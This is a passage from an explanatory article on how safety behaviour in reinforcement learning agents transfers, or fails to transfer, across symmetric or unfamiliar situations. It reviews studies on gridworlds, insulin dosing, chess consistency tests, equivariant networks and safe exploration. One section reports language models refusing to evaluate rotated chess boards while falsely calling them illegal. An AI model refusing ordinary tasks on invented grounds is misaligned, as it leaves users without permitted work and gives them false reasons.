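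Training an agent on more layouts makes them harder to memorise. In 2019 Zachary Kenton, Angelos Filos, Yarin Gal and Owain Evans tested how much this helps, in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*. They trained DQN agents on 5×5 grids with one lava cell, varied the number of training layouts, and ran the agents in layouts they had not seen. Agents that performed perfectly in training still walked into lava in new layouts, even after training on 1,000 layouts.

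Two additions reduced these catastrophes, and OATML (2019), the Oxford group behind the study, explains both in a summary. The first is an ensemble of nine networks that each estimate the value of every action. The agent takes the action with the highest average estimate. Suppose a step to the left leads into lava, and eight networks value it at −0.9 while the ninth values it at +0.9. An agent using only the ninth network might take that step, but the average across all nine is −0.7. The second addition is a blocker, a classifier that predicts whether an action will be catastrophic. If the predicted probability is above 50 per cent, the blocker prevents the agent from taking the action.

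In the platform game CoinRun, similar methods did not significantly reduce catastrophes. However, the ensemble's uncertainty helped to predict whether a catastrophe would follow within a few steps. Kenton and colleagues suggest using these predictions to decide when to ask a human to intervene.

Averaging networks removes only errors that differ between them. If the lava is always on the left in training, nine copies of the checklist network from the corridor example all favour moving towards the lava in the mirrored corridor, and so does their average. A blocker trained on the same layouts also has no examples of lava on the right.

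Random test layouts also mix rotated or mirrored versions of training layouts with layouts that are new in other ways. There are 13,800 ways to place an agent, a goal and a lava cell on separate cells of a 5×5 grid, and nearly every layout has seven rotated or mirrored versions. If the 1,000 training layouts are a random sample of these, about 40 per cent of the unseen layouts have at least one transformed version in the training set. We cannot tell from an overall catastrophe rate whether the agents did any better on those.

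### Unfamiliar patients

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) reports a larger test on simulated patients with diabetes. The agent sees glucose readings and recent insulin and meals, and recommends insulin doses and food. Blood glucose should stay between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and low values are more dangerous than high ones in the short term.

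The researchers tested eight algorithms designed to keep a cost within a limit, across three clinical settings (type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, and type 2 with and without one) and three age groups. In each case they trained an algorithm on a single patient, then ran the resulting policy on patients it had not been trained on. The training targets were to keep glucose in the healthy range more than 80 per cent of the time and to keep a risk index, which weights low glucose more heavily, below 5.

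Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on their training patients, but none did on average on the new patients. Their time in range fell by between 8 and 13 percentage points, to between 74 and 78 per cent. A fall of ten points means 2.4 fewer hours in range each day. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, performed about the same on both groups, but it had never learned to control glucose. It kept glucose in range only 37 per cent of the time in training and 39 per cent on new patients.

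These patients differ in how strongly and how quickly insulin acts, which the agent cannot observe directly. The same dose at the same reading may be right for one patient and too much for another. The closest match in the corridor is the swapped wiring, where the view stays the same but the effect of the action changes. Because the patients are not transformed versions of one another, a fall in safety is not evidence that the policies break a symmetry.

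Kwon and colleagues then added a shield, a program that checks the policy's recommendations while it runs:

1. It takes the insulin doses that the policy considers most likely and pairs each with every available meal size.
2. A separate network predicts the patient's glucose for each combination. This network adapts to the patient by using recent readings to reweight a set of patterns it has learned.
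3. The shield makes a combination less likely if the prediction falls below 80 mg/dL, which leaves a margin of 10 above the danger limit, or rises too high.
4. If glucose is already below 60, the shield recommends carbohydrates and blocks insulin, whatever the prediction.

A theorem explains the margin. Suppose that, with probability 1 − α, the network never overestimates glucose by more than 10 during the period it predicts. If a combination passes the check for low glucose, the prediction stays at 80 or above, so the true value stays at 70 or above with the same probability. This guarantee requires the assumption about the network's error to hold for the new patient. Safety therefore depends on whether the predictor, rather than the policy, transfers to that patient, and the predictor at least uses some evidence about them.

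The shield recovered much of the lost safety. For type 2 patients with a pump, it raised time in range by 14 percentage points for the algorithms PPO-Lag and CPO, to 93 and 95 per cent respectively. For type 1 patients, six of the eight algorithms met both training targets on average with the shield, compared with one without it. The shield did little for PCPO, whose time in range stayed below 46 per cent everywhere, because it can only choose among actions that the policy proposes. For type 2 patients without a pump, the shield raised PPO-Lag's time in range by 4 points but also made glucose fluctuate more.

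An agent can also use evidence about its surroundings without a separate predictor. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network whose input includes the history of its own actions, rewards and costs. Its weights stay fixed after training, but its behaviour changes as the history grows. The user sets a limit on the cost of each episode. In tasks where the positions of the goal and obstacles fell outside those used in training, reward rose and cost fell over successive episodes.

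Such an agent could in principle discover that its buttons had been rewired. The method suits harms that are tolerable in small amounts, since some harm may occur while the agent learns. It would not help a robot if its first contact with lava would destroy it.

### Metamorphic testing

A tester who wants to check a chess program's judgement of a position directly needs to know the right answer, and for most positions nobody does. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. Metamorphic testing, which Tsong Yueh Chen, Shing Chi Cheung and Siu Ming Yiu proposed in 1998, avoids this problem by comparing the program's outputs with each other.

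Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) give a general form of such tests in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. The tester chooses a relation P between inputs and a relation Q between outputs, such that whenever inputs satisfy P, the correct outputs must satisfy Q. The tester then gives the program inputs that satisfy P and checks whether its outputs satisfy Q. In chess, P might be "the second board is the first one rotated" and Q "the two evaluations are equal".

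For an agent in the corridor, P says that M is the mirror image of T, and Q is

π(left | M) = π(right | T)

"Always go right" fails this test, and no one has to say which move is correct in either corridor.

If two evaluations violate Q, at least one of them is wrong, but the test does not identify which. A policy that violates Q may not be wrong at all, since an agent may break a tie between two equally good actions differently in two mirrored layouts. Passing is even weaker evidence, because a program that rates every chess position as a draw passes every test of this kind, as does an agent that always goes towards the lava.

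### Chess engines on rotated boards

Chess suits these tests because its rules determine exactly which positions are equivalent. Rotating the board by quarter turns or reflecting it doesn't change who should win, provided that there are no pawns, which move in only one direction, and no castling, which requires the king and rook to be on their original squares. In any position, the two sides can also be swapped by exchanging the colours, flipping the board and letting the other player move.

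Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that plays far better than any human. It uses a neural network and a search through possible continuations to rate a position from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. In the standard setting, the search covered 400 positions, called nodes. The researchers generated 200,000 random pawnless boards, applied seven rotations and reflections to each, and recorded the largest change in evaluation. To test swapping sides, they used 400,000 positions from master games.

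| Change in evaluation | Rotated or reflected pawnless boards | Sides swapped |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0.05 | 20.2% | 0.4% |
| More than 0.25 | 0.6% | 0.01% |
| More than 0.5 | 0.09% | below 0.01% |

Leela was consistent most of the time, but it made a very large error on about 180 of the 200,000 boards (0.09 per cent). Rotating or reflecting a board changed its estimated chance of winning by up to 69 percentage points.

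The two columns are not quite comparable, because one records the largest of seven changes on artificial boards and the other records a single change in real games. Taking the largest of seven cannot explain the whole gap, though. If at least one of the seven changes exceeds 0.05 on 20.2 per cent of boards, the average rate per transformation is at least 20.2/7, or 2.9 per cent, which is still seven times the rate for swapped sides.

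Leela's input format probably explains part of the rest. Like DeepMind's AlphaZero, on which its design is based, Leela encodes the board from the viewpoint of the player to move, so its network receives almost the same input after the sides are swapped.

#### Deeper search and adversarial search

The engine slowly becomes more consistent as it searches deeper. The clearest figures for Leela come from a different check, which tests whether the evaluation stays about the same after the engine plays its own recommended move. When Leela searched eight times as many nodes, the share of cases in which the evaluation changed by more than 0.05 fell from 19.5 to 6.5 per cent, and the share in which it changed by more than 0.25 fell from 0.2 to 0.03 per cent.

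Stockfish, another very strong engine, provides similar evidence for rotated and reflected boards. Fluri and colleagues ran a version with a hand-written evaluation formula at two levels of search. The share of boards whose evaluation changed by more than 0.5 after rotation or reflection was 6.9 per cent with 81,000 nodes and 0.4 per cent with about 4.1 million. Both runs used the same formula, so the extra search must have corrected many of its inconsistencies.

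Random boards may understate how bad the worst cases are, so the researchers also used a genetic algorithm. It starts with random boards, keeps those whose evaluation changes most under a half turn, and combines and alters them to produce new ones. With Leela searching 1,600 nodes, 0.05 per cent of random boards had a change above 0.5, compared with between 0.2 and 0.5 per cent in three runs of the genetic algorithm. The algorithm found fewer small changes than random sampling did because it favoured boards with large ones.

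The same could matter for safety testing. A failure rate measured on random situations applies only if the agent later meets random situations. If an opponent chooses the situations, or if the agent's own planning leads it to states that it wrongly rates as good, it will fail more often than it did in the test.

#### The order of moves

To look more closely at search depth, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, repeated an earlier study that had found many violations in Stockfish when it searched only ten half-moves (moves by one player) ahead. They confirmed its results, then doubled the search depth and added 21,000 positions from games on the website Lichess.

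On these realistic positions at the greater depth, the evaluations of left–right mirror images rarely differed by more than 30 centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. For each of 200 sampled realistic positions, the violations stopped beyond some depth. The deeper search did not help on the original test set, which included random boards and chess puzzles. Violations under a swap of sides became more frequent there, by about 7 percentage points on average.

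Martin and colleagues traced most of the differences at low depth to the order in which Stockfish examines moves. The engine lists the legal moves in an arbitrary order and skips lines that cannot improve on what it has already found. In a mirrored position, the list is not the mirror image of the original, so the engine skips different lines. When the researchers forced it to use the mirrored order, more than 95 per cent of the differences on random positions disappeared at a depth of ten half-moves. At a depth of twenty, the change removed only about 10 per cent of the differences, although many of the others became small.

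They describe this behaviour as a feature rather than a bug, because a symmetric order would take extra computing time without making the engine stronger. This is reasonable for chess, but an arbitrary order can matter more for an agent near a hazard. In the two mirrored layouts, an agent that always took the first of two equally good actions broke the vase in only one.

### Language models on rotated boards

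Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave similar tests to six language models. Each model received a position as a line of text in standard chess notation, which lists the pieces row by row from the top of the board, and had to return an evaluation in centipawns. The researchers used 500 pairs of positions for each transformation. They counted a pair as consistent if both answers were ordinary scores and, after allowing for the change of sign in a colour swap, differed by at most 300 centipawns, roughly the value of a knight or bishop.

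| Model | Half turn, no pawns | Left–right mirror | Colour swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.6% | 76.0% | 77.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8% | 73.2% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.2% | 65.2% | 75.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.6% | 27.2% | 32.2% |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 9.0% | 71.0% | 50.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.6% | 42.8% | 34.0% |

In one colour-swap pair, for example, Stockfish evaluated White as 447 centipawns behind in the original position and 425 ahead after the swap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered −450 both times, which was almost exactly right for the original position but had the wrong side winning after the swap.

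Rotation often caused the models to misread the board. They declined to evaluate 1,367 of the rotated positions, compared with 355 of the same positions before rotation. In most of these answers they declared the position illegal, 818 times because of a supposed extra king, although every rotated position had exactly one king of each colour. Hu and colleagues suggest that the models rely on the usual form of the notation, in which Black's home rows come first. A half turn typically puts the white pieces in those rows instead, while a left–right mirror leaves every piece in its row.

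#### Castling and missing answers

Some of the pairs are not exactly equivalent. In 223 of the rotation pairs and 349 of the mirror pairs, a player could still have the right to castle in the original position but not in the transformed one. The researchers kept such a pair only if Stockfish's evaluations of the two positions differed by at most 80 centipawns.

Inexact pairs cannot explain the poor results on rotation. The other 277 rotation pairs are exactly equivalent, and even if they included all 53 of the best model's consistent pairs, only 19 per cent of them would be consistent. The mirror results are less certain, because only 151 of those pairs are exact. Colour swaps keep positions equivalent, because the castling rights change sides along with the pieces.

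The way a tester counts missing answers can also change the result. The average gap on rotated boards covered only pairs in which a model gave ordinary scores to both positions, which GPT-5.1 did in 366 pairs and DeepSeek Chat in only 32. The averages for models other than GPT-5.1 left out most of their failures, which were refusals or false announcements of a forced checkmate. GPT-5.1 seemed to be the worst model because it had the largest average gap, at 2,531 centipawns. A safety test should also count refusals separately from wrong answers, since refusing may be harmless in situations where a wrong move would cause harm.

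The models date from late 2025, and only Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned at length before answering. Stronger models have appeared since, so the percentages are not a guide to current systems. Each model answered each question only once, so some of the differences may be due to random variation between answers. But when the researchers described the same position in words instead of notation, 54 to 97 per cent of the pairs were consistent. Random variation and the change of wording together therefore caused far fewer failures than rotation did.

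### From evaluations to harm avoidance

These results show that strong performance does not guarantee consistent judgement. When castling plays no part, the rules of chess make a board and its mirror image equivalent, so a real difference between the positions cannot explain why Leela rates them differently. That kind of explanation remains possible in the diabetes study, where the patients did differ.

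A change in an agent's evaluation of a position does not always change the move it chooses. Suppose an agent values its best move at 0.60 and the next best at 0.20. If the value of the best move drops by 0.25 in the mirror image, it is still the higher of the two at 0.35, and the agent makes the same choice. If the two moves start at 0.60 and 0.58, a drop of 0.05 is enough to change the choice. The rates for rotated boards do not include these gaps between moves, so they do not show how often an engine would play a different move.

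Evaluations matter more directly when a safety mechanism compares them with a threshold, as the blocker in the lava gridworlds does. If the blocker estimates an action's risk at 55 per cent in the training layout and 45 per cent in the mirror image, and the threshold lies between the two, it blocks the action in the training layout and allows it in the mirror image.

Chess also has no separate measure of harm. Two equal evaluations mean that the program predicts equally good results, just as the reward for reaching the goal was the same with and without the vase. Leela also learned by playing against itself, so it played both colours, and nobody trained it to avoid a threat on only one side of the board.

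Metamorphic tests can examine decisions too. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then changed each suspect's criminal record. In 78 cases, or 5 per cent, the model denied bail with the original record but granted it with a worse one. A worse record should never make bail more likely, so the test checks the order of the two decisions rather than whether they are equal. A similar test for an agent could add a hazard to a path and check that the agent never becomes more likely to take that path.

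### The missing mirror experiment

The nearest match to a mirror test of danger avoidance comes from robot manipulation. *MirrorDuo* (2026) tested robot policies on mirrored versions of tasks they had learned from demonstrations with objects arranged on one side. The scene looked nearly symmetric to the camera. One policy, MirrorDiffusion, never succeeded in the mirrored arrangement unless its training included mirrored copies of the demonstrations. For another, BC-RNN, adding only mirrored copies left success near zero. Its success rate rose to 53 per cent on one task and 32 per cent on another when the copies were combined with other aids, such as a vision network already trained on ordinary images.

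These failures are consistent with the theory of ordinary training. However, the robots learned by imitation, not from rewards or penalties, and the scenes contained no danger. A robot that fails to pick up an object on the other side may do nothing useful, which is different from walking into a hazard.

*Transfer Reinforcement Learning across Homotopy Classes* (2021) studies agents that have learned to pass a barrier on one side and are then trained further to pass it on the other. Some of the barriers are physical, and others are sets of undesirable states. Two paths belong to the same homotopy class if one can gradually be bent into the other without crossing a barrier, so paths to the left and right of a barrier are in different classes. The study measures how well an agent learns the new route with more training, and in one case an agent starting from scratch learned it best. For safety,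 it matters more what the agent does on the other side before any further training.

A direct experiment in a lava gridworld would take little compute. The designer could remove every layout with lava to the right of the agent from the training set, train as usual, and then compare three groups of test layouts: the training layouts, their exact mirror images, and new layouts with lava on the left. Without the third group, a failure in the mirror images could mean that the agent fails in any new layout. Some of the mirrored layouts should have the lava between the agent and the goal, so that heading for the goal and avoiding the lava require different moves.

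## Ways to make the transfer happen

A designer who knows that a task has a symmetry can use it in training or in the network's design, rather than rely on the agent to discover it. For the training corridor T and its mirror image M, the designer needs two maps, one that mirrors states and one that mirrors actions. The designer can then add mirrored experience to the training data, penalise asymmetric actions, or build a network that cannot act asymmetrically. These methods differ in how exactly the trained agent follows the symmetry. All three do harm if the world lacks the symmetry, for example if only the mirrored corridor contains a vase.

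### Mirrored copies of experience

Data augmentation adds a transformed copy of each training step. When the agent steps left in T and receives a reward of −1, the program also records a step right in M with the same reward. If the program tracks cost, it copies that too. With a lookup table, this amounts to copying each learned value to its symmetric partner, as Zinkevich and Balch suggested.

The copy must transform the action as well as the state. Van der Pol and colleagues note that most augmentation methods change only the state, for example by shifting an image slightly, and assume that the actions keep the same values. If a program mirrored the picture of T but kept the action, it would record that stepping right in M earns +1, and so train the agent to walk into the lava.

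Augmentation usually makes a network only approximately symmetric. In the one-unit network with the signed code, the constant term pushed the agent to the right in both corridors. Training in T raises this term, and training on the mirrored copies lowers it. If all weights start at zero and every update uses both copies, these effects cancel and the symmetry is exact. But networks normally start with random weights. Suppose the constant term starts at 0.5, and training continues until the other weights contribute 3 to the total z in T. The constant term has then shrunk to about 0.2, and the agent steps into the lava 4 per cent of the time in T and 6 per cent in M, compared with 5 per cent in T and 27 per cent in M for the network trained only in T.

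### A penalty for asymmetry

Instead of adding data, one can penalise the network when its outputs for a state and its mirror image do not match. Consistency training for language models applies a similar idea to reworded prompts. In Reflex, Zhen and colleagues add two penalties to PPO:

policy penalty = ‖π(f(s)) − g(π(s))‖²

value penalty = (V(f(s)) − V(s))²

Here f mirrors states, g mirrors actions, π(s) is the policy's output in state s, and V(s) is the estimated return from s. If the policy outputs the probabilities of going left and right, the policy penalty in T is 2 for "always go right", about 0.1 for the signed network trained only in T, and 0 for any equivariant policy.

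The program can compute both penalties without the agent entering M, because it only has to feed the network a mirrored description. But the penalties are also zero for an agent that steps into the lava in both corridors, so the reward in T has to rule that out.

The designer must know how mirroring changes each part of the state. A left–right mirror, for example, leaves an upward velocity the same but reverses a spin about the vertical axis. For a walking robot, the program must also swap the left and right legs' readings. Zhen and colleagues checked by hand that each task's rewards and transitions had this mirror symmetry.

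Reflex was tested on six simulated control tasks, with PPO and with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old experience. The SAC version trains the value estimates on each step and its mirrored copy, with the same target for both, instead of penalising the policy. The table gives average final returns over five training runs.

| Task | PPO | PPO with Reflex | SAC | SAC with Reflex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
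| Pole on a cart | 796 | 893 | 996 | 997 |
| Three poles on a cart | 144 | 155 | 175 | 190 |
| Double pendulum | 5,894 | 6,175 | 9,343 | 9,347 |
| WalkerRun | 148 | 183 | 754 | 810 |
| Walker2d | 2,724 | 3,673 | 4,488 | 5,043 |
| Ant | 2,809 | 3,729 | 4,756 | 5,375 |

With Reflex, PPO reached its usual final score after 40 to 63 per cent of the training steps, and SAC after 11 to 44 per cent. Final return improved most for PPO on the three walking tasks, but results on those tasks also varied widely between runs. Removing the value penalty hurt PPO more than removing the policy penalty.

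These results are about speed and reward. The experiments do not test what an agent does on a side that training left out, because a pole can fall to either side during ordinary training. The symmetry is also only approximate, because training trades the penalty off against reward. A penalty weight of 0.1 worked best, and weights of 0.25 or more made learning unstable. Zhen and colleagues reduce the weight steadily to zero by the end of training, which gave higher returns than a fixed weight. This schedule is a drawback for safety, because in the corridor, further training in T would push the constant term up again as the penalty faded.

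### Networks that cannot break the symmetry

An equivariant network has the symmetry built into its weights. In the one-unit network, mirroring the corridor must flip the sign of z, which swaps the probabilities of left and right. With the signed code, the two input weights must therefore be opposite and the constant term must be zero. With the checklist code, the weights must have the form (u, v, −u, −v), again with no constant term. Training in T raises u and v, so z rises in T and falls by the same amount in M. The agent therefore learns to avoid the lava in M without any experience there, and the symmetry is exact throughout training.

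Researchers used to work out such constraints by hand for each kind of transformation. Van der Pol and colleagues automated this with a formula that projects any layer onto the equivariant ones:

S(W) = average of K⁻¹WL over all transformations

W holds the layer's weights, L transforms its input and K transforms its output. For the mirror, the formula averages over two transformations, the reflection and leaving everything unchanged. In the signed network, the formula keeps the two input weights and removes the constant term, which caused the difference between the two corridors. If the network has only a large constant term, so that the agent always goes right, the formula removes that term and the agent picks a side at random.

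To build a layer, the program applies the formula to many random weight matrices and extracts a small set of basis matrices from the results. Training then adjusts only how much of each basis matrix to use. A stack of such layers is also equivariant. The designer only has to specify how states and actions transform, but the transformations must be reversible.

These networks learned faster than ordinary ones at balancing a pole, catching prey on a grid and playing Pong. In Pong they also learned faster than two versions of augmentation. One version fed both the state and its mirror image to an ordinary network, mirrored the second output back and averaged the two. If the agent also averages when it acts, this policy is exactly equivariant too, so exact symmetry does not require special layers. But averaging can make the agent less safe in the training corridor. For the signed network trained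 only in T, averaging raises the lava rate in T from 5 to 16 per cent, and the rate in the other corridor is also 16 per cent. Van der Pol and colleagues also tried making only the early layers equivariant. This also sped up learning in Pong, but the ordinary layers on top can break the symmetry.

Another exact method, canonicalisation, converts every state to a standard version before the network receives it. In the corridor, a program could flip the view whenever the lava is on the right, and flip the network's action back. Even a network that always goes right would then be safe. In M, it receives a picture of T and chooses right, which the program turns into left. But the program has to recognise where the lava is, and it needs a rule for scenes that are their own mirror images.

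### How much experience a symmetry saves

If an agent learns by making mistakes, a symmetry can also reduce the number of mistakes it needs to make, because it has to step into the lava on one side only. Mazouz and colleagues estimate the saving. They count the episodes in which the agent's policy falls more than ε short of the best expected return. Without symmetry, and leaving out logarithmic factors, a known upper bound is

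H² × C × |S| × |A| × ln(1/δ) / ε²

where H is the length of an episode, C the largest number of states that can follow any one action, |S| and |A| the numbers of states and actions, and δ the permitted probability that the bound fails. Mazouz and colleagues apply this bound to the quotient MDP. They divide |S|, |A| and C by the sizes of their orbits under the symmetry. They derive a lower bound in the same way, with |S| and |A| reduced.

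Dividing |A| by the size of an orbit can overstate the saving. The mirror puts "left" and "right" in one orbit, so the division leaves a single action, but the corridor's quotient needs two, one towards the lava and one towards the goal. Counting orbits of state-action pairs, as Cioba and colleagues do, is safer. This reduces the count by at most a factor equal to the number of transformations, which is 2 for the mirror.

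The bounds also assume that the agent knows the rewards and that the designer knows the exact symmetry. A version for continuous tasks requires similar states and actions to have similar rewards and outcomes. In addition, every transformation except the trivial one must change every state and action. This excludes the mirror symmetry of the pole on a cart, because an upright, motionless pole in the centre is its own mirror image.

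In experiments on a ring of N positions, the saving in steps grew with N but did not match the predicted factor of N. With 5 positions, the equivariant learner needed slightly more steps than the ordinary one (290 against 281). With 35 positions, it needed 1,351 steps and the ordinary learner needed 6,207, or 4.6 times as many. With 40, it needed 2,157 and the ordinary learner needed 177,334, or 82 times as many. On 5×5×5 Rubik's cubes, the ordinary learner solved 43 per cent, an equivariant network 81 per cent and canonicalisation 84 per cent.

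Cioba and colleagues build the symmetry into the learner's kernel, which measures how similar two inputs are. They average each similarity over all transformed versions, so the learner treats "left in T" and "right in M" as the same input. Their bound on the reward lost during training shrinks by a factor equal to the number of transformations, which is 8 for the rotations and reflections of a square. On 40 random test layouts of Frozen Lake, a grid with holes in the ice, the method earned more reward than an ordinary kernel, although both were still improving when training stopped.

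### Safety certificates for mirrored situations

A symmetry can also extend a safety check. A barrier function h assigns a number to each state and is zero or positive only in safe states. From every state with h ≥ 0, some action must satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. If the controller always picks an action that satisfies this condition, the system never leaves the set where h ≥ 0.

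Suppose a drone must stay at least 1 metre from a wall and controls its speed directly. If x is its distance from the wall in metres, one can use h = x − 1 and α(h) = h. The drone may then approach at no more than x − 1 metres per second, so its limit is 2 metres per second when it is 3 metres away and 0 when it is 1 metre away.

*Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions* (June 2025) trains a neural network to serve as h for swarms of drones, together with a policy. States in the training data count as unsafe if they contain a collision, and as safe if simulating the policy from them leads to no collision within a fixed time. The loss is high when h has the wrong sign or falls too quickly.

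A certificate h learned in some configurations also covers their transformed copies if h is invariant and the dynamics are equivariant, meaning that a transformed action in a transformed state has the transformed effect. If x′ and u′ are the transformed versions of a state x and an action u, then h(x′) = h(x) by invariance, and h changes at the same rate in both cases because the dynamics are equivariant. The inequality therefore holds for x′ and u′ exactly when it holds for x and u. Without invariance, a network might certify a state but not its mirror image, which would restrict the controller unnecessarily.

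The policy theorem concerns a controller that starts from a nominal action, the one that would be best if there were nothing to hit, and chooses the closest action that satisfies the barrier inequality. The theorem is that this choice is equivariant if the dynamics are equivariant and both the task's objective and h are invariant. This holds because the nominal action and the set of permitted actions both transform with the state, and the transformations preserve distances between actions. The closest permitted action in the transformed state is therefore the transformed version of the original choice.

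When a robot drives straight at a pillar, a deterministic equivariant policy has to steer straight ahead. With a valid barrier function, the robot can brake, which is also a symmetric action. It then avoids the collision but may get stuck in front of the pillar.

In simulated swarms, the better of two equivariant versions was safer than its ordinary counterpart. With 64 drones, 98.8 per cent avoided all collisions, compared with 96.5 per cent for the ordinary version. With 512 drones in the same space, the number of collisions per drone fell from 1.51 to 0.51. The other equivariant version was little safer than its ordinary counterpart. Some drones still collided, so the method as a whole was not safe everywhere. An error in an invariant certificate also carries over to every transformed copy of a situation, just as a correct value does. The designers also had to choose the right symmetry.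 Gravity makes a scene turned on its side different from the original, so they used only shifts and rotations about the vertical axis.

### Practising on analogous actions

Most of these methods still let the agent make mistakes in at least one version of the situation. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2021) describes Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), an algorithm that aims to avoid them altogether. The paper compares it to a tightrope walker who practises on a rope a few feet above the ground before crossing between two towers.

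The agent knows the rewards in advance, and a negative reward marks a dangerous action. It does not know where its actions lead, so it may not realise that a harmless-looking step makes later danger unavoidable. An analogy between two state-action pairs, (s, a) and (t, b), supplies two pieces of information. A map m matches each possible next state of the first pair with a next state of the second, and a number Δ limits how much their probabilities differ:

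Σ |P(s′ | s, a) − P(m(s′) | t, b)| ≤ Δ

where the sum runs over the next states s′. On two ropes that behave identically, the walker's movements match and Δ is 0. An analogy can also relabel actions, for example by matching "left" in T with "right" in M.

The agent starts with a set of actions that the designer guarantees to be safe, and enlarges it as follows:

1. It tries safe actions, counts the outcomes and computes a margin of error for each set of estimated probabilities.
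2. For an action it has not tried, it borrows the estimate of an analogous action and adds Δ to the margin.
3. It selects actions with no negative reward and a margin below τ/2, where τ is a known minimum for every transition probability that is not zero. With such a small margin, an outcome with an estimated probability of zero is impossible, not just rare.
4. It keeps only actions that it can reach from the safe set and that offer a way back.
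5. It removes any action that might lead to a state with no safe action, repeats the last two steps until nothing changes, and adds the remaining actions to the safe set.

This can take a lot of practice, even with a perfect analogy. With five states and a 1 per cent chance that a margin is wrong, an action must be tried 257 times if τ is 0.5 and about 25,600 times if τ is 0.05.

To save effort, the agent first plans a route to the goal under optimistic assumptions. If the whole route lies in the safe set, the agent follows it. Otherwise, it practises only the actions analogous to the uncertain ones on the route or on the way back from them.

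Roderick and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs. This is much stronger than a low risk per step, because even a risk of 0.1 per cent per step gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one dangerous action in 1,000 steps. They also prove a polynomial bound on the number of steps at which the agent does noticeably worse than the best safe policy. This second guarantee requires that the agent can move around the safe set reasonably quickly, and that every action it needs to return to it has a close analogue it can already practise safely. Without such analogues, the agent may stay safe but never reach the goal.

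The experiments used a grid of islands surrounded by danger and a platform game in which a bad jump could doom the agent. The designers treated actions as analogous if they were the same action in nearby cells or on the same type of surface, such as ice or sand. ASE and the other safe algorithms never entered a dangerous state. Three ordinary algorithms entered an average of 85, 915 and 5,016 dangerous states in the grid, and 83, 768 and 542 in the game. These three used the same analogies, so transferring knowledge was not enough to keep the agent safe without a check before each new action. The analogies linked similar places rather than mirror images, and were correct by design. If a designer sets Δ too low, the guarantee no longer holds.

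The return requirement also rules out the original corridor, where either step ends the episode. ASE would need a goal cell that the agent can leave again.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

ASE depends on a safe place to practise. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace it with a mentor who shows the agent what to do when asked. The agent starts with no data about the environment and has to decide when to ask. Let μ(x, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action a in situation x, and let π\*(x) be the mentor's action there. Local generalisation is the assumption that, for some number L and any two situations x and y,

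|μ(x, π\*(x)) − μ(x, π\*(y))| ≤ L × (distance between x and y)

Copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do in the current one.

The assumption keeps the action's label the same, so "right" stays "right", which works against transfer between mirror images. The mentor goes right in T, but copying that in M lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 1 to 0, so L times the distance between the corridors must be at least 1. The signed code puts them 2.83 apart, so an L of 0.36 is enough. The agent then has to treat M as unfamiliar and ask again, which is safe but takes one more question. If the state records only the agent's position, the distance between T and M is 0, and no L satisfies the assumption.

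Plaut and colleagues show that local generalisation is not enough by itself. In the worst case, an agent that asks the mentor for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor can always avoid one. Local generalisation is enough if the mentor's policy also belongs to a class that an agent could learn by trial and error when mistakes are harmless. As the number of steps grows, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all steps then approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero.

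*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to earning reward in MDPs with infinitely many states, where some mistakes are permanent and nobody resets the agent. In the paper's example of why the agent needs a mentor, one of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which without help. With a mentor, its average reward per step approaches the mentor's, and it again asks for help less and less often.

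The bound on lost reward depends strongly on the number of features. It grows with the number of steps T as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the dimension of the space in which the agent measures distance. Ignoring constants, the bound on average loss per step after a million steps is about 0.03 in one dimension and 0.53 in ten.

ASE needs people to supply correct analogies and a safe starting set, and it works with a finite number of states. The mentor approach needs a mentor who is available whenever the agent asks. Its guarantee is relative to that mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor may be just as careless.

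A designer who knows the mirror symmetry could combine asking for help with canonicalisation. If the program flips every view so that the lava is on the left before it measures distances, the mentor's answer in T also covers M. But if the symmetry is false, the agent will not ask for help in M, where it needs it.

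## Situations that look equivalent and are not

Few real tasks are exactly symmetric. One motor may be stronger than its twin, or a cupboard may stand against only one of two walls. An agent with a built-in symmetry still has to treat both sides alike, so transferring behaviour from one side to the other can cause harm.

### Causes of broken symmetry

Robots with matching limbs are still physically uneven. In *Symmetry Considerations for Learning Task Symmetric Robot Policies* (2024), Mittal, Rudin and colleagues trained the four-legged robot ANYmal to climb boxes in front of and behind it. The real robot had an uneven payload and worn actuators (the motors that move its joints), so its front and back ends could need different commands to get the same result. They argue that exact equivariance, which requires mirrored commands in mirrored situations, can be a handicap on such a robot. They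 instead used mirrored copies of experience in training, which left the policy some room to adapt, and the robot climbed in nearly the same way in both directions.

*Leveraging Symmetry in RL-based Legged Locomotion Control* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches on other four-legged robots. The exactly equivariant network did best in simulation. On real robots, the network trained on mirrored copies coped with slight asymmetries in the dynamics, but the exactly equivariant network still performed the task more evenly on both sides. Small hardware differences therefore do not always make exact symmetry the worse choice.

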